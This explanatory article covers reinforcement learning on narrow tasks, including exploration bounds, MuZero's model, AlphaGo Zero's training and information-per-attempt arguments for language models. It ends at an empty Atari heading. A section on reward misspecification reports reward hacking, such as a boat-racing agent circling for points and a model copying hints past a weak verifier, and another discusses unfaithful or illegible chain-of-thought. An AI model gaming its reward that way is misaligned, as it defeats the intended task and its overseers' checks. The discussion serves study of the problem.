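# Reinforcement learning on a single task: how a narrow objective speeds learning and what it costs in human understanding

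## What does it mean to train a system by reward on one task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to show the system how a person would do the job. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and negotiation, and AI companies now use it heavily on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

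People often claim that rewarding a system for its results on one well-defined task makes it learn that task fast, sometimes surpassing the best human players within days. The claimed tradeoff is that the skill stays narrow and people find the strategies hard to understand. "Fast", "narrow" and "understand" can each mean several things, so they need to be defined before the evidence is discussed.

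### A game with seven counters

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

A *state* is the situation in which the system must choose, here the number of counters left. An *action* is a choice open to it, here taking one counter or taking two. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the full pile to the last counter. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the system did, and the natural choice here is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *policy* is the rule that gives the action in each state. For this game, the policy would fit in seven lines. For a harder game, it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

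Because the reward arrives only at the end, the system needs to tell good positions from bad ones in the middle of the game. A *value function* does this by estimating the total future reward to expect from a situation. Suppose the system keeps a table with one number for each size of pile it might leave its opponent. Leaving nothing counts as 1, since that wins the game. Every other number starts at 0.5, a guess that the system wins half the time. On most turns it makes the move that leaves the pile with the highest number. Now and then it moves at random, because otherwise it might never discover that a move it rarely tries is better. After each turn, except a random one, it shifts the number for the pile it left on its previous turn a tenth of the way towards the number for the pile it has just left.

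In its first game, the system might leave six, the opponent take two, the system leave three, the opponent take one, and the system take the last two. The entry for three then rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The entry for six stays at 0.5, because the entry for three was still 0.5 when the system compared the two. If the same game comes up again, the entry for three rises to 0.595 and the entry for six to 0.505. So a win first raises the value of the position just before it, and over many games the increase spreads back towards the opening. After a loss, the entry for the last pile the system left moves towards 0. After enough games against a strong opponent, the entries for three and six settle near 1 and the rest near 0, so the system's policy is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible.

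The general objective has the same shape. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes it as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts beside earlier reward. In the counter game every reward but the last is 0 and γ can be 1, so the sum comes down to the chance of winning.

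### Copying people, or scoring results

*Imitation learning* would start from a record of human games and train the policy to give a higher probability to the move the person made in each recorded state. Formally, it maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and a human action a, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s.

Suppose most people facing four counters take two, which is a mistake because the opponent can then take the other two and win. A policy that matches the record perfectly will make this mistake as often as people did. It will still get a perfect score on the measure it was trained to maximise, because that measure doesn't take into account who won.

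Reinforcement learning on the same game doesn't use the record of human play. Taking two from four loses to any competent opponent, so the learner comes to make that move rarely, however many people favour it. Without that record, the learner plays more or less at random at first and suffers many losses that a few human examples would have prevented. The two methods are easy to combine, and developers often begin with imitation and continue with reward.

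### Playing against copies and looking ahead

The counter game needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it gets stronger as the learner does, and no person has to play. Self-play also works for cooperative tasks, where the copies are partners.

Many game programs add *lookahead search*. Before moving, the program works through possible continuations: take one, the opponent takes two, take one again, and so on. With seven counters it can follow every line to the end, but a large game has too many lines, so it uses the policy to pick which ones to examine, stops partway, and uses the value function to estimate the outcome. The search usually finds a better move than the policy would alone, so its move is a useful training target. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero this way in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They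 adjusted its network to predict the search's moves and the winner of each self-play game, then searched again with the improved network.

### Language models and answers a program can check

A language model learns by imitation before it learns by reward, so it does not begin from random play. Its developers first train it to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then usually train it to imitate good answers to sample questions.

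The vocabulary carries over with little change. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker. The reward is 1 if the finished text contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the share of questions the model gets right on the first try.

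A reward of this kind is a *verifiable reward*, one that a program can compute. In one of Lambert's examples, a model adds up the prime numbers below 20, writes out its working and puts the result in a box, and a script compares that result with 77. In another, the model writes a function for the Fibonacci sequence, and the script runs it on inputs whose outputs are known. A checker does not always need a stored solution. *RLVE* (2025), a set of automatically generated training tasks, includes a Sudoku checker that tests only whether the grid obeys the rules, because a puzzle may have several valid solutions. No such script exists for judging an explanation of opportunity cost, so developers train a second model on people's preferences between answers and use its scores as the reward.

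Training repeatedly samples several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the correct ones more likely. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all its answers receive the same score. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which set out a recipe for further training Llama 3.1, a pretrained language model, with this method as the last stage.

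### When the score measures the wrong thing

Suppose the designer of the counter game, hoping to speed things up, gives one point for every counter the player takes. A player who loses can then score higher than one who wins. For example, a player who takes two counters, then two more, and loses scores 4, while a player who takes one counter on each of three turns and wins scores 3.

This is *reward misspecification*, a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever the stand-in used for training, r̃, does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective, r*. Training can then lead to *reward hacking*, where the system shifts towards behaviour that raises r̃ and lowers r*. For example, a boat-racing agent circled for bonus points and never finished the race.

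A gap between the measured reward and the true one may do little harm until the learner is capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the learner's capability, for instance by changing its network size or training time. More capable agents often earned more of the measured reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

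Verifiable rewards can have the same fault. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker tested only the last pair in a model's answer, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair. Copying the hint received the same reward as solving the problem. A baffling strategy may therefore be a good solution that people had missed, or it may be a way to get the reward without doing the intended task.

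### Three ways to be "not interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" freely, seldom defined it, and meant several different things by it. People also tend to mix up three complaints about systems trained by reward.

One is that people cannot follow the policy's internal calculations. Lipton's strictest test asks whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The seven-line card passes, even though reward produced it. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that a user of a small table of learned values can see why one action beats another by reading the table. A network with millions of parameters fails the test, even if its developers trained it to copy people. Lipton notes that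 human brains fail too. Passing depends on the form of the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *interpretable policies* in the form of decision trees or equations, which researchers either learn directly or fit afterwards to a trained network. But a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

A different complaint is that the behaviour is unfamiliar. It works, but experts would not choose it or cannot at first explain it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses the term "explicable" for the opposite, behaviour that matches what a person expects of the agent on that task. Familiarity is separate from readability. "Leave a multiple of three" is a very readable rule, yet taking a single counter from a pile of four may look timid to someone new to the game. A network that copies human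 games makes familiar moves, but its internal workings are unreadable.

The last complaint is about what the system writes, either its messages to others or its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this reasoning legible if a person with the user's language abilities can follow it, and they grade it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Legible reasoning may still be mistaken, or it may be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility but define it differently, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

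Training by reward most directly affects how unfamiliar a system's behaviour becomes and how illegible its writing becomes. Imitation ties a system to what people do and how they write, but a reward that depends only on the result lets the system reach it in any way that works. If only the final number in a solution is checked, the working can take any form that helps. Emmons and colleagues list changes to the rewards among the ways that readable reasoning could disappear. A language model's initial training on human text works against both effects, and developers can add a penalty for drifting from that starting point, although Lambert notes that several dropped the penalty for long runs on verifiable problems. Others, including the makers of DeepSeek R1, reward the model for keeping to one language while it reasons.

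### Fast, and narrow

"Fast" learning can mean few attempts, little computing or little elapsed time. *Sample efficiency* refers to how few attempts, or data points, a method needs to reach a given level of skill. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) observes that it matters most for a physical robot. With a simulator that runs quickly, elapsed time is often the better measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to report all three measures, since a method can need fewer attempts and still take longer.

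*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that on simulated movement tasks, the widely used algorithm PPO often reached strong performance in less time than two rivals, despite its lower sample efficiency, because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulation in parallel. The rivals ran in their default configurations, so the result reflects common practice more than the algorithms themselves. Elapsed time also doesn't measure the total computing used. Lambert mentions a run of nearly four weeks on 220 processors for the open model Olmo 3 Think, which would have taken one processor about sixteen years. For language models, even the number of data points is ambiguous, because a model trained with verifiable rewards may attempt the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

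An objective or a skill can be narrow, and one can be narrow without the other. The counter-game table is narrow in both respects, since its reward covers one game and it has no entries for a pile of twenty or for any other game. The reward stage for Tülu 3 used only mathematics prompts, but by Lambert's account the model kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks, most of which it had before that stage began. Some developers now use narrow objectives to build a broadly skilled model. Kimi K3's developers trained nine specialist models and DeepSeek V4's trained more than ten, each for its own domain, and each team then trained a single general model to reproduce what its specialists could do.

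## Why does a single objective make learning efficient?

A learner that knows its reward in advance can leave much of its environment unexplored, because it only has to find out which actions lead to more of that reward. Theorists have worked out how many attempts this can save. Practical systems can also exploit a single objective by planning with a simplified model of their environment, or by using lookahead search, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did to learn about every move from each game's result.

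### Counting the attempts

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that explores before it receives a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each state. While exploring, it plays a number of episodes and records which states follow which actions. Once it receives the reward function, it must compute a good policy from these records alone, so they must be good enough for any reward function it might be given.

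The results cover *tabular* problems, where the learner treats every state separately, as in the counter game's table, so nothing it learns in one state carries over to another. A problem has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode earns at most H. The learner succeeds if its policy's average total reward per episode is within ε of the highest average any policy can earn.

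With one reward function known from the start, the number of episodes needed grows as H²SA/ε². To be ready for any reward function, the learner needs a number that grows as H²S²A/ε². Both are lower bounds, meaning that on the hardest problems of a given size no method can do better, apart from a constant factor. Take 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, and drop the constants:

one known reward: 10² × 100 × 4 / 1² = 40,000 episodes

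any later reward: 10² × 100² × 4 / 1² = 4,000,000 episodes

These figures show relative size and are not a forecast of a real training run. Setting ε = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the proof of the larger bound requires ε to be below about 0.21 in a problem with ten steps. At ε = 0.2, both figures are 25 times larger, so the second is still 100 times the first.

### Where the extra factor comes from

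An action taken in one state might lead to any of 100 next states. If the learner knows its reward, each next state has a value, and all that matters about the action is the average of those values, weighted by how likely each next state is. The learner can estimate that average by trying the action repeatedly and averaging the values of the states it reaches. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the typical error after 100 tries is at most 0.05, whether there are 100 possible next states or a million. The learner also has to estimate the next states' values, but those estimates are averages too, one for each action in each state.

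Now suppose the reward is still unknown and all 100 next states are equally likely. After 100 tries, about 37 of them will not have come up. If the reward turns out to be 1 in exactly those states and 0 elsewhere, its true average is about 0.37, but the average estimated from the tries is 0. To avoid such errors for every possible reward function, the learner must estimate the whole probability distribution over next states, and the number of tries this takes rises in proportion to the number of next states.

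Jin and colleagues built their proof on a state of this kind. Each action leads from it to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities, and to serve every reward function, a learner must detect the small differences between those probabilities. They then placed many of these states at the ends of a branching path and used rewards that could send the learner to any of them. The learner therefore has to estimate a full distribution for every action in every such state. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, it needs 400 averages for one objective and 40,000 probabilities for all objectives together.

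### One task, many tasks, every task

There are two possible explanations for this efficiency. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that a learner that knows the reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward. A single objective may also require less knowledge, regardless of where the learner spends its time.

The evidence favours the second explanation, at least for worst-case guarantees. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) introduces UCBZero, an algorithm that explores without receiving rewards. A bonus for rarely tried actions keeps it visiting every state it can reach. For a single task, its guarantee is as good as that of UCB-H, the reward-guided algorithm it adapts. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) gives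 a stronger result for rewards drawn from a limited class. Its algorithm also explores without rewards, and the main term in the number of samples it needs matches the lower bound for one known reward. Focus may still help in particular problems, such as when most of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

Adding tasks also requires far fewer extra episodes than the factor of S suggests. Zhang and colleagues showed that for N tasks, the number of exploration episodes needs to grow only with the logarithm of N, because the same records can be used for every task. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 triples log N, whereas learning each task from scratch would take 100 times as many episodes. More tasks give more chances that some estimate is badly wrong, but extra data makes each such error exponentially less likely. This is consistent with the result of Jin and colleagues, whose proof uses a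 number of reward functions exponential in S. The logarithm of that number is proportional to S, which accounts for the extra factor. Preparing for a dozen objectives therefore takes only a little more exploration than preparing for one, and the large increase comes from preparing for every conceivable objective.

In some problems, preparing for any reward function takes no more episodes than learning for a single known one, apart from factors of H. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed this for *linear* problems, in which a known list of d features describes each action in each state, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next states are linear functions of those features. A learner can then use its experience of states with similar features to predict what will happen in a state it has never visited. They found a method that prepares for any reward function in a number of episodes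 that grows as d²H⁵/ε², and proved that a single known reward can require d²H²/ε². This comparison is between the hardest problems with d features. Tabular problems are a special case with d = SA, and for them the extra factor of S remains.

Ridel and Cohen also proved that when the effect of an action in a tabular problem depends on the time step, preparing for any reward takes at least H³S²A/ε² episodes. An existing method already achieved this bound up to logarithmic factors. Learning for one known reward in the same setting takes H³SA/ε² episodes. Both numbers are H times larger than when the effect doesn't depend on the time step, so preparing for any reward still takes S times as many episodes as learning for one.

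### Models that are right only about value

No table could hold every position in Go or every screen of a video game. Systems for such problems often learn a *model*, which predicts the next state and reward, and use it to plan. Researchers usually train the model to predict everything that happens, but Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model of limited size should use its capacity only for what affects value.

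To define this precisely, take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. One step of looking ahead from a state s gives

(Tπ v)(s) = the average of r + γv(s′),

where the policy picks the action, r is the resulting reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later reward. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same answer as the environment for every policy and function in the set, in every state.

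Suppose a robot moves around a room where a lamp switches on or off with probability 0.3 at each step. The robot's reward depends only on its position, and its policy doesn't depend on the lamp. One move takes it to a spot worth 0.9 with probability 0.8, and otherwise to a spot worth 0.4. Ignoring immediate reward and discounting, the move is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A model that wrongly predicts that the lamp never changes gives the same value, so the error does no harm on this task. If the robot's owner later rewards it for reaching the door while the lamp is on, the same model will lead to bad choices.

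More objectives allow fewer such errors. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the set of policies and functions grows, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, and policies that together cover every action, each independent function fixes 400 averages, one for each state-action pair. It takes 100 such functions to determine the model completely, which is another way to explain the factor of S.

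They also tested whether the idea helps in practice. They trained value-equivalent and conventional models on the same randomly gathered data, restricted the capacity of both, and compared the resulting policies. In a four-room grid and a simple catching game, with value functions of random policies as the targets, the value-equivalent models did better at every capacity, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was smallest.

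A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), showed that a model can be wrong about parts of the environment and still support perfect planning. If the model predicts the correct value for every policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, then the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality.

Competence at many goals, by contrast, requires something close to a full model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals. Its method offers an agent a choice between two goals that it cannot achieve together. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to reach, so the method can use enough of these choices to estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For an agent that performs optimally on sequences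 of up to 51 sub-goals, the method recovers a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though the agent failed some goals completely.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its behaviour need not reveal anything about those probabilities. A Go program falls between the two cases because it has a single goal that takes many moves to reach, so neither theorem establishes how much of a model it must contain. An agent may not need a broad range of rewards to learn an accurate model. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher and Fellows, 2026), agents trained on only a handful of reward functions encoded accurate models of several simple environments.

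### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known system to learn a model of this kind. It trains its model to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search recommends, but the model never has to reproduce the next board or screen. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces a measure of how far its model is from value equivalence.

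The resulting model is far from perfect, however. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout) and compared the learned models with the true simulators. Predictions a step or so ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with each further step, even when the model was used to evaluate the policy that had gathered its training data. Errors were larger for sequences of actions that this policy seldom took. On the first two tasks, models saved early in training also gave poor evaluations of the better policies the same agents developed later.

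This limits how much the agent can gain by planning. MuZero's search normally prioritises moves that its policy favours. He and colleagues removed that guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model. This partly worked on the cart task and failed completely on the other two. With the guidance restored, planning did better than the policy alone in the cart and lander tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true simulator. The guidance helps partly because it directs the search towards actions for which the model is accurate.

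So a model trained for one objective can be even narrower than that objective requires, and may be reliable only for behaviour close to what the agent already does. The tasks were small and had no randomness, so the results may not carry over to the versions of MuZero that play board games or to other methods. But part of the problem lies in the training loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's loss and others like it, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and proposed corrections.

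### How AlphaGo Zero learned from each game

AlphaGo Zero, MuZero's predecessor, started with the exact rules of Go, so it could work out what any move would do to the board without learning a model. It still had to learn which moves were good. As in the counter game, the only reward came at the end, but a game of Go can run to hundreds of moves.

Its neural network takes in the current and recent board positions. It outputs a list **p** of probabilities for the 362 possible moves, including a pass, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The network's parameters are random at the start of training, so it plays randomly at first.

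Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far. U encourages the search to try moves it has neglected:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. At first, the network's probabilities largely determine which moves the search explores. As a move collects visits, its U shrinks and its average evaluation Q counts for more. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

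After 1,600 simulations, the program turns each move's share of the visits into a new list of probabilities, **π**. Silver and colleagues report that **π** usually selects much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, **p**. The program samples from **π** for the first 30 moves of a game, which adds variety, and then plays the most-visited move.

When the game ends, the program labels every position with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It stores each position together with its **π** and z. A game of 200 moves therefore supplies 200 training examples, each with two targets, even though the rules of Go produced only one result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

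l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last is a small penalty on large parameters, with its own constant c, to discourage the network from memorising its examples.

Suppose a position has three plausible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The network's v is 0.2, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 1.13, and would fall to about 0.90 if the network matched the search exactly. An update therefore raises v and shifts probability toward the second move.

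The search matters because players often win despite a blunder. If the policy were trained only on results, every move the winner made would become more likely, including the blunder, and it would take many games to show how much the blunder lowers the chance of winning. The search compares the alternatives within a single position, so **π** can give the blunder a low probability even when z is 1.

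The search evaluates positions using v, which is useless at first. But simulations near the end of a game can reach a finished board, which the rules score exactly. So v can become accurate for late positions first and then for earlier ones, as it did in the counter game, and the search improves as v does.

The single objective also gave the developers a simple test of progress. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. Only if it won more than 55 percent of those games did it replace the previous best and begin generating the training games.

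AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, so it could try out any line of play in simulation without risk. Its developers also built in the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The exploration bounds do not explain how fast it learned, since they concern learners that must discover how their environment works. A robot learning to handle unfamiliar objects also has a single objective, but it has no comparable simulator.

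### Three days of self-play

The main training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 games a second. The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so it had to play many games in parallel. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months, starting from human games.

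After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played it against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialised AI processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them spread over many machines. Some of the improvement came from a better network design rather than from learning without human games. In a separate comparison on identical training data, the design changes added well over 1,000 points to the program's Elo rating. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75 percent of the time.

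To isolate the effect of human data, a second network with the same design learned from a large collection of human games. It used the same loss function, with two changes. The target **π** put all its weight on the move the person had played, and the error in predicting the winner counted for a hundredth as much, to stop the network from memorising results. This network played better at first, but the self-taught one beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

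The human-trained network was nevertheless better at predicting professionals' moves. Its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions, against 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. It had learned to predict human moves from a fixed record, while the self-taught network learned from search recommendations that improved as the network did.

Silver and colleagues list a lower error in predicting the winners of professional games for the self-taught network (0.177) than for the human-trained one (0.207), although they write that the human-trained network was also better at this. The reduced weight on predicting winners may explain some of that difference.

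A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and relied on some hand-designed board features. It had already won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human data had not limited it to human-level play.

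The search remained essential after training. Without it, the network from the 40-day run had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. The network alone was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion.

Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-taught program may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The larger network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves in 51.3 percent of positions, slightly more often than the network trained for three days, so any such difference did not simply grow with more training and a larger network.

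## By what measure is reinforcement learning fast?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. A person who finished one game an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play as many. The program therefore learned quickly in elapsed time but slowly in terms of the number of games it needed. For language models, researchers also argue about another measure of speed, the amount of information that training supplies per unit of computing. Reinforcement learning looks extremely slow by that measure, yet it can greatly improve a pretrained model's performance on a task within a few hundred training steps.

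### At most one bit per attempt

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how many bits a language model could learn from pretraining and from reward. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then sees the correct one. At first, each correct token can supply up to 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of about 65,000. Later the model can guess much of the text from context, so each token supplies less. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the training.

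A reward for a right or wrong answer arrives only once per episode. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a reasoning episode, partly because the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem. At that length, the model learns less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, which is at least 30,000 times less per token than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode runs to a million tokens, so the model would learn less than 1 bit per million tokens.

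The ceiling of one bit follows from the formula for binary entropy. If the model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.5, an attempt supplies exactly 1 bit on average. At p = 0.01, a success supplies 6.64 bits because it is so unlikely, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure supplies only about 0.0145 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt. Developers who keep only problems that the model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time stay above 0.72 bits per attempt. Self-play has a similar effect, since a player facing its own copy wins about half its games.

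A weak model learns very little from a typical attempt, like someone guessing the four-digit code to a lock. The first guess will probably rule out only one of 10,000 codes, which provides about 0.0015 bits of information, and finding the code takes 5,000 guesses on average. Someone who watches the owner open the lock once learns the whole code, or 13.3 bits. If each tenfold improvement in success rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model that almost never succeeds at first will spend most of its training in the range where reward provides almost no information.

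When every sampled answer to a question fails, reward supplies nothing at all. GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, gives answer i in the group the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, every weight is 0 if every answer fails. With a success rate of 1 percent and groups of eight, this happens 92 percent of the time.

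Ord notes that the estimates are ceilings, so a model may absorb less than the maximum from either kind of training, and that partial credit can raise the ceiling for reward. He adds that a bit about whether the model completed its task is usually worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. He considers reward excellent for learning a narrow task in great depth, and cites the superhuman Go and Atari programs, but he worries that so little information cannot produce the breadth that pretraining does.

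In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also measures slowness by how much extra computing improves a model's score, reading the figures from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Multiplying the computing for reward training by 100 raised o1's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, from about 33 to 66 percent. Multiplying the computing for answering questions by 100 raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. At those rates, reward training needs roughly 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more at the answering stage.

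Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response that this argument rests on slopes estimated from a few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute.

### Few bits, all of them about the task

Reward training provides little information per token, yet a strong pretrained model often makes clear gains within tens of steps and comes close to mastering a task within hundreds or a few thousand. Information per token therefore does not by itself determine how fast a model learns. One reply to Ord's argument is that the bits from reward are indeed few, but they all concern success at the task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining concerns other things, such as which name comes next in a list or how a particular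 writer punctuates. For learning the task, this other information is noise that can drown out the useful part of the pretraining signal.

On this account, reward training works because a strong model needs only a small, precise change, which a few bits of relevant information can specify. By the same reasoning, reward would be a hopeless way to teach a model a language from scratch.

There is good evidence that the change can be small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. In reward training on mathematics, the smallest standard add-on, which had 3 million parameters to the model's 8 billion, did as well as training the whole model. The lab had expected this because rewards supply few bits of information. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards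 could supply at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reward without first imitating worked solutions, received at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, over 10,400 steps.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, while adjusting only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes (208 bits). Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached 83 percent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and supervised training reached 84 percent.

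Their explanation resembles the reply to Ord. A worked solution does not show which of its features matter, so the model must try to learn all of them. When the model learns from reward, features that lead to success correlate with high scores over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

Two details weaken the comparison. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, so it also had to learn an unfamiliar style, and Morris and colleagues note that results might differ if it trained on its own solutions. The starting score is also uncertain. A second set of results, which takes its baseline from another team's evaluation, lists the same untrained model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8 percent. Much of the first gain may therefore reflect prompting or answer format. The gain is harder to dismiss on more difficult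 problems such as the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 3.3 to 16.0 percent.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts removes the problem of unfamiliar style. Supporters of the noise account point out that this method trains on every token and yet usually works less well than training with reward. But *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, calculates that filtering a model's attempts for successes supplies only about a bit per attempt, because the model wrote the text itself and the only new information is which attempts passed. Both methods therefore receive similarly little information, and Ord's count does not predict that either will work better.

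In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols under an invented grammar, so that a program could check every step. Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved the model faster at first but then stalled, while reinforcement learning with GRPO kept improving it. Some successful attempts contained invalid steps, and fine-tuning taught the model to repeat those along with the useful ones. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a step that is more common in failures becomes less likely.

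This supports the idea that imitation preserves irrelevant or harmful detail. It doesn't isolate noise as the cause, because fine-tuning also discarded the failures, which contained some information.

The broader claim, that irrelevant bits limit what a model learns about a task during pretraining, is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same worked solutions, but leaving errors on tokens that don't affect the answer out of one copy's training loss. That copy would receive less information, so it should learn the task no faster if learning speed depends on the number of bits, but faster if the irrelevant bits act as noise.

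### Atari games from scratch

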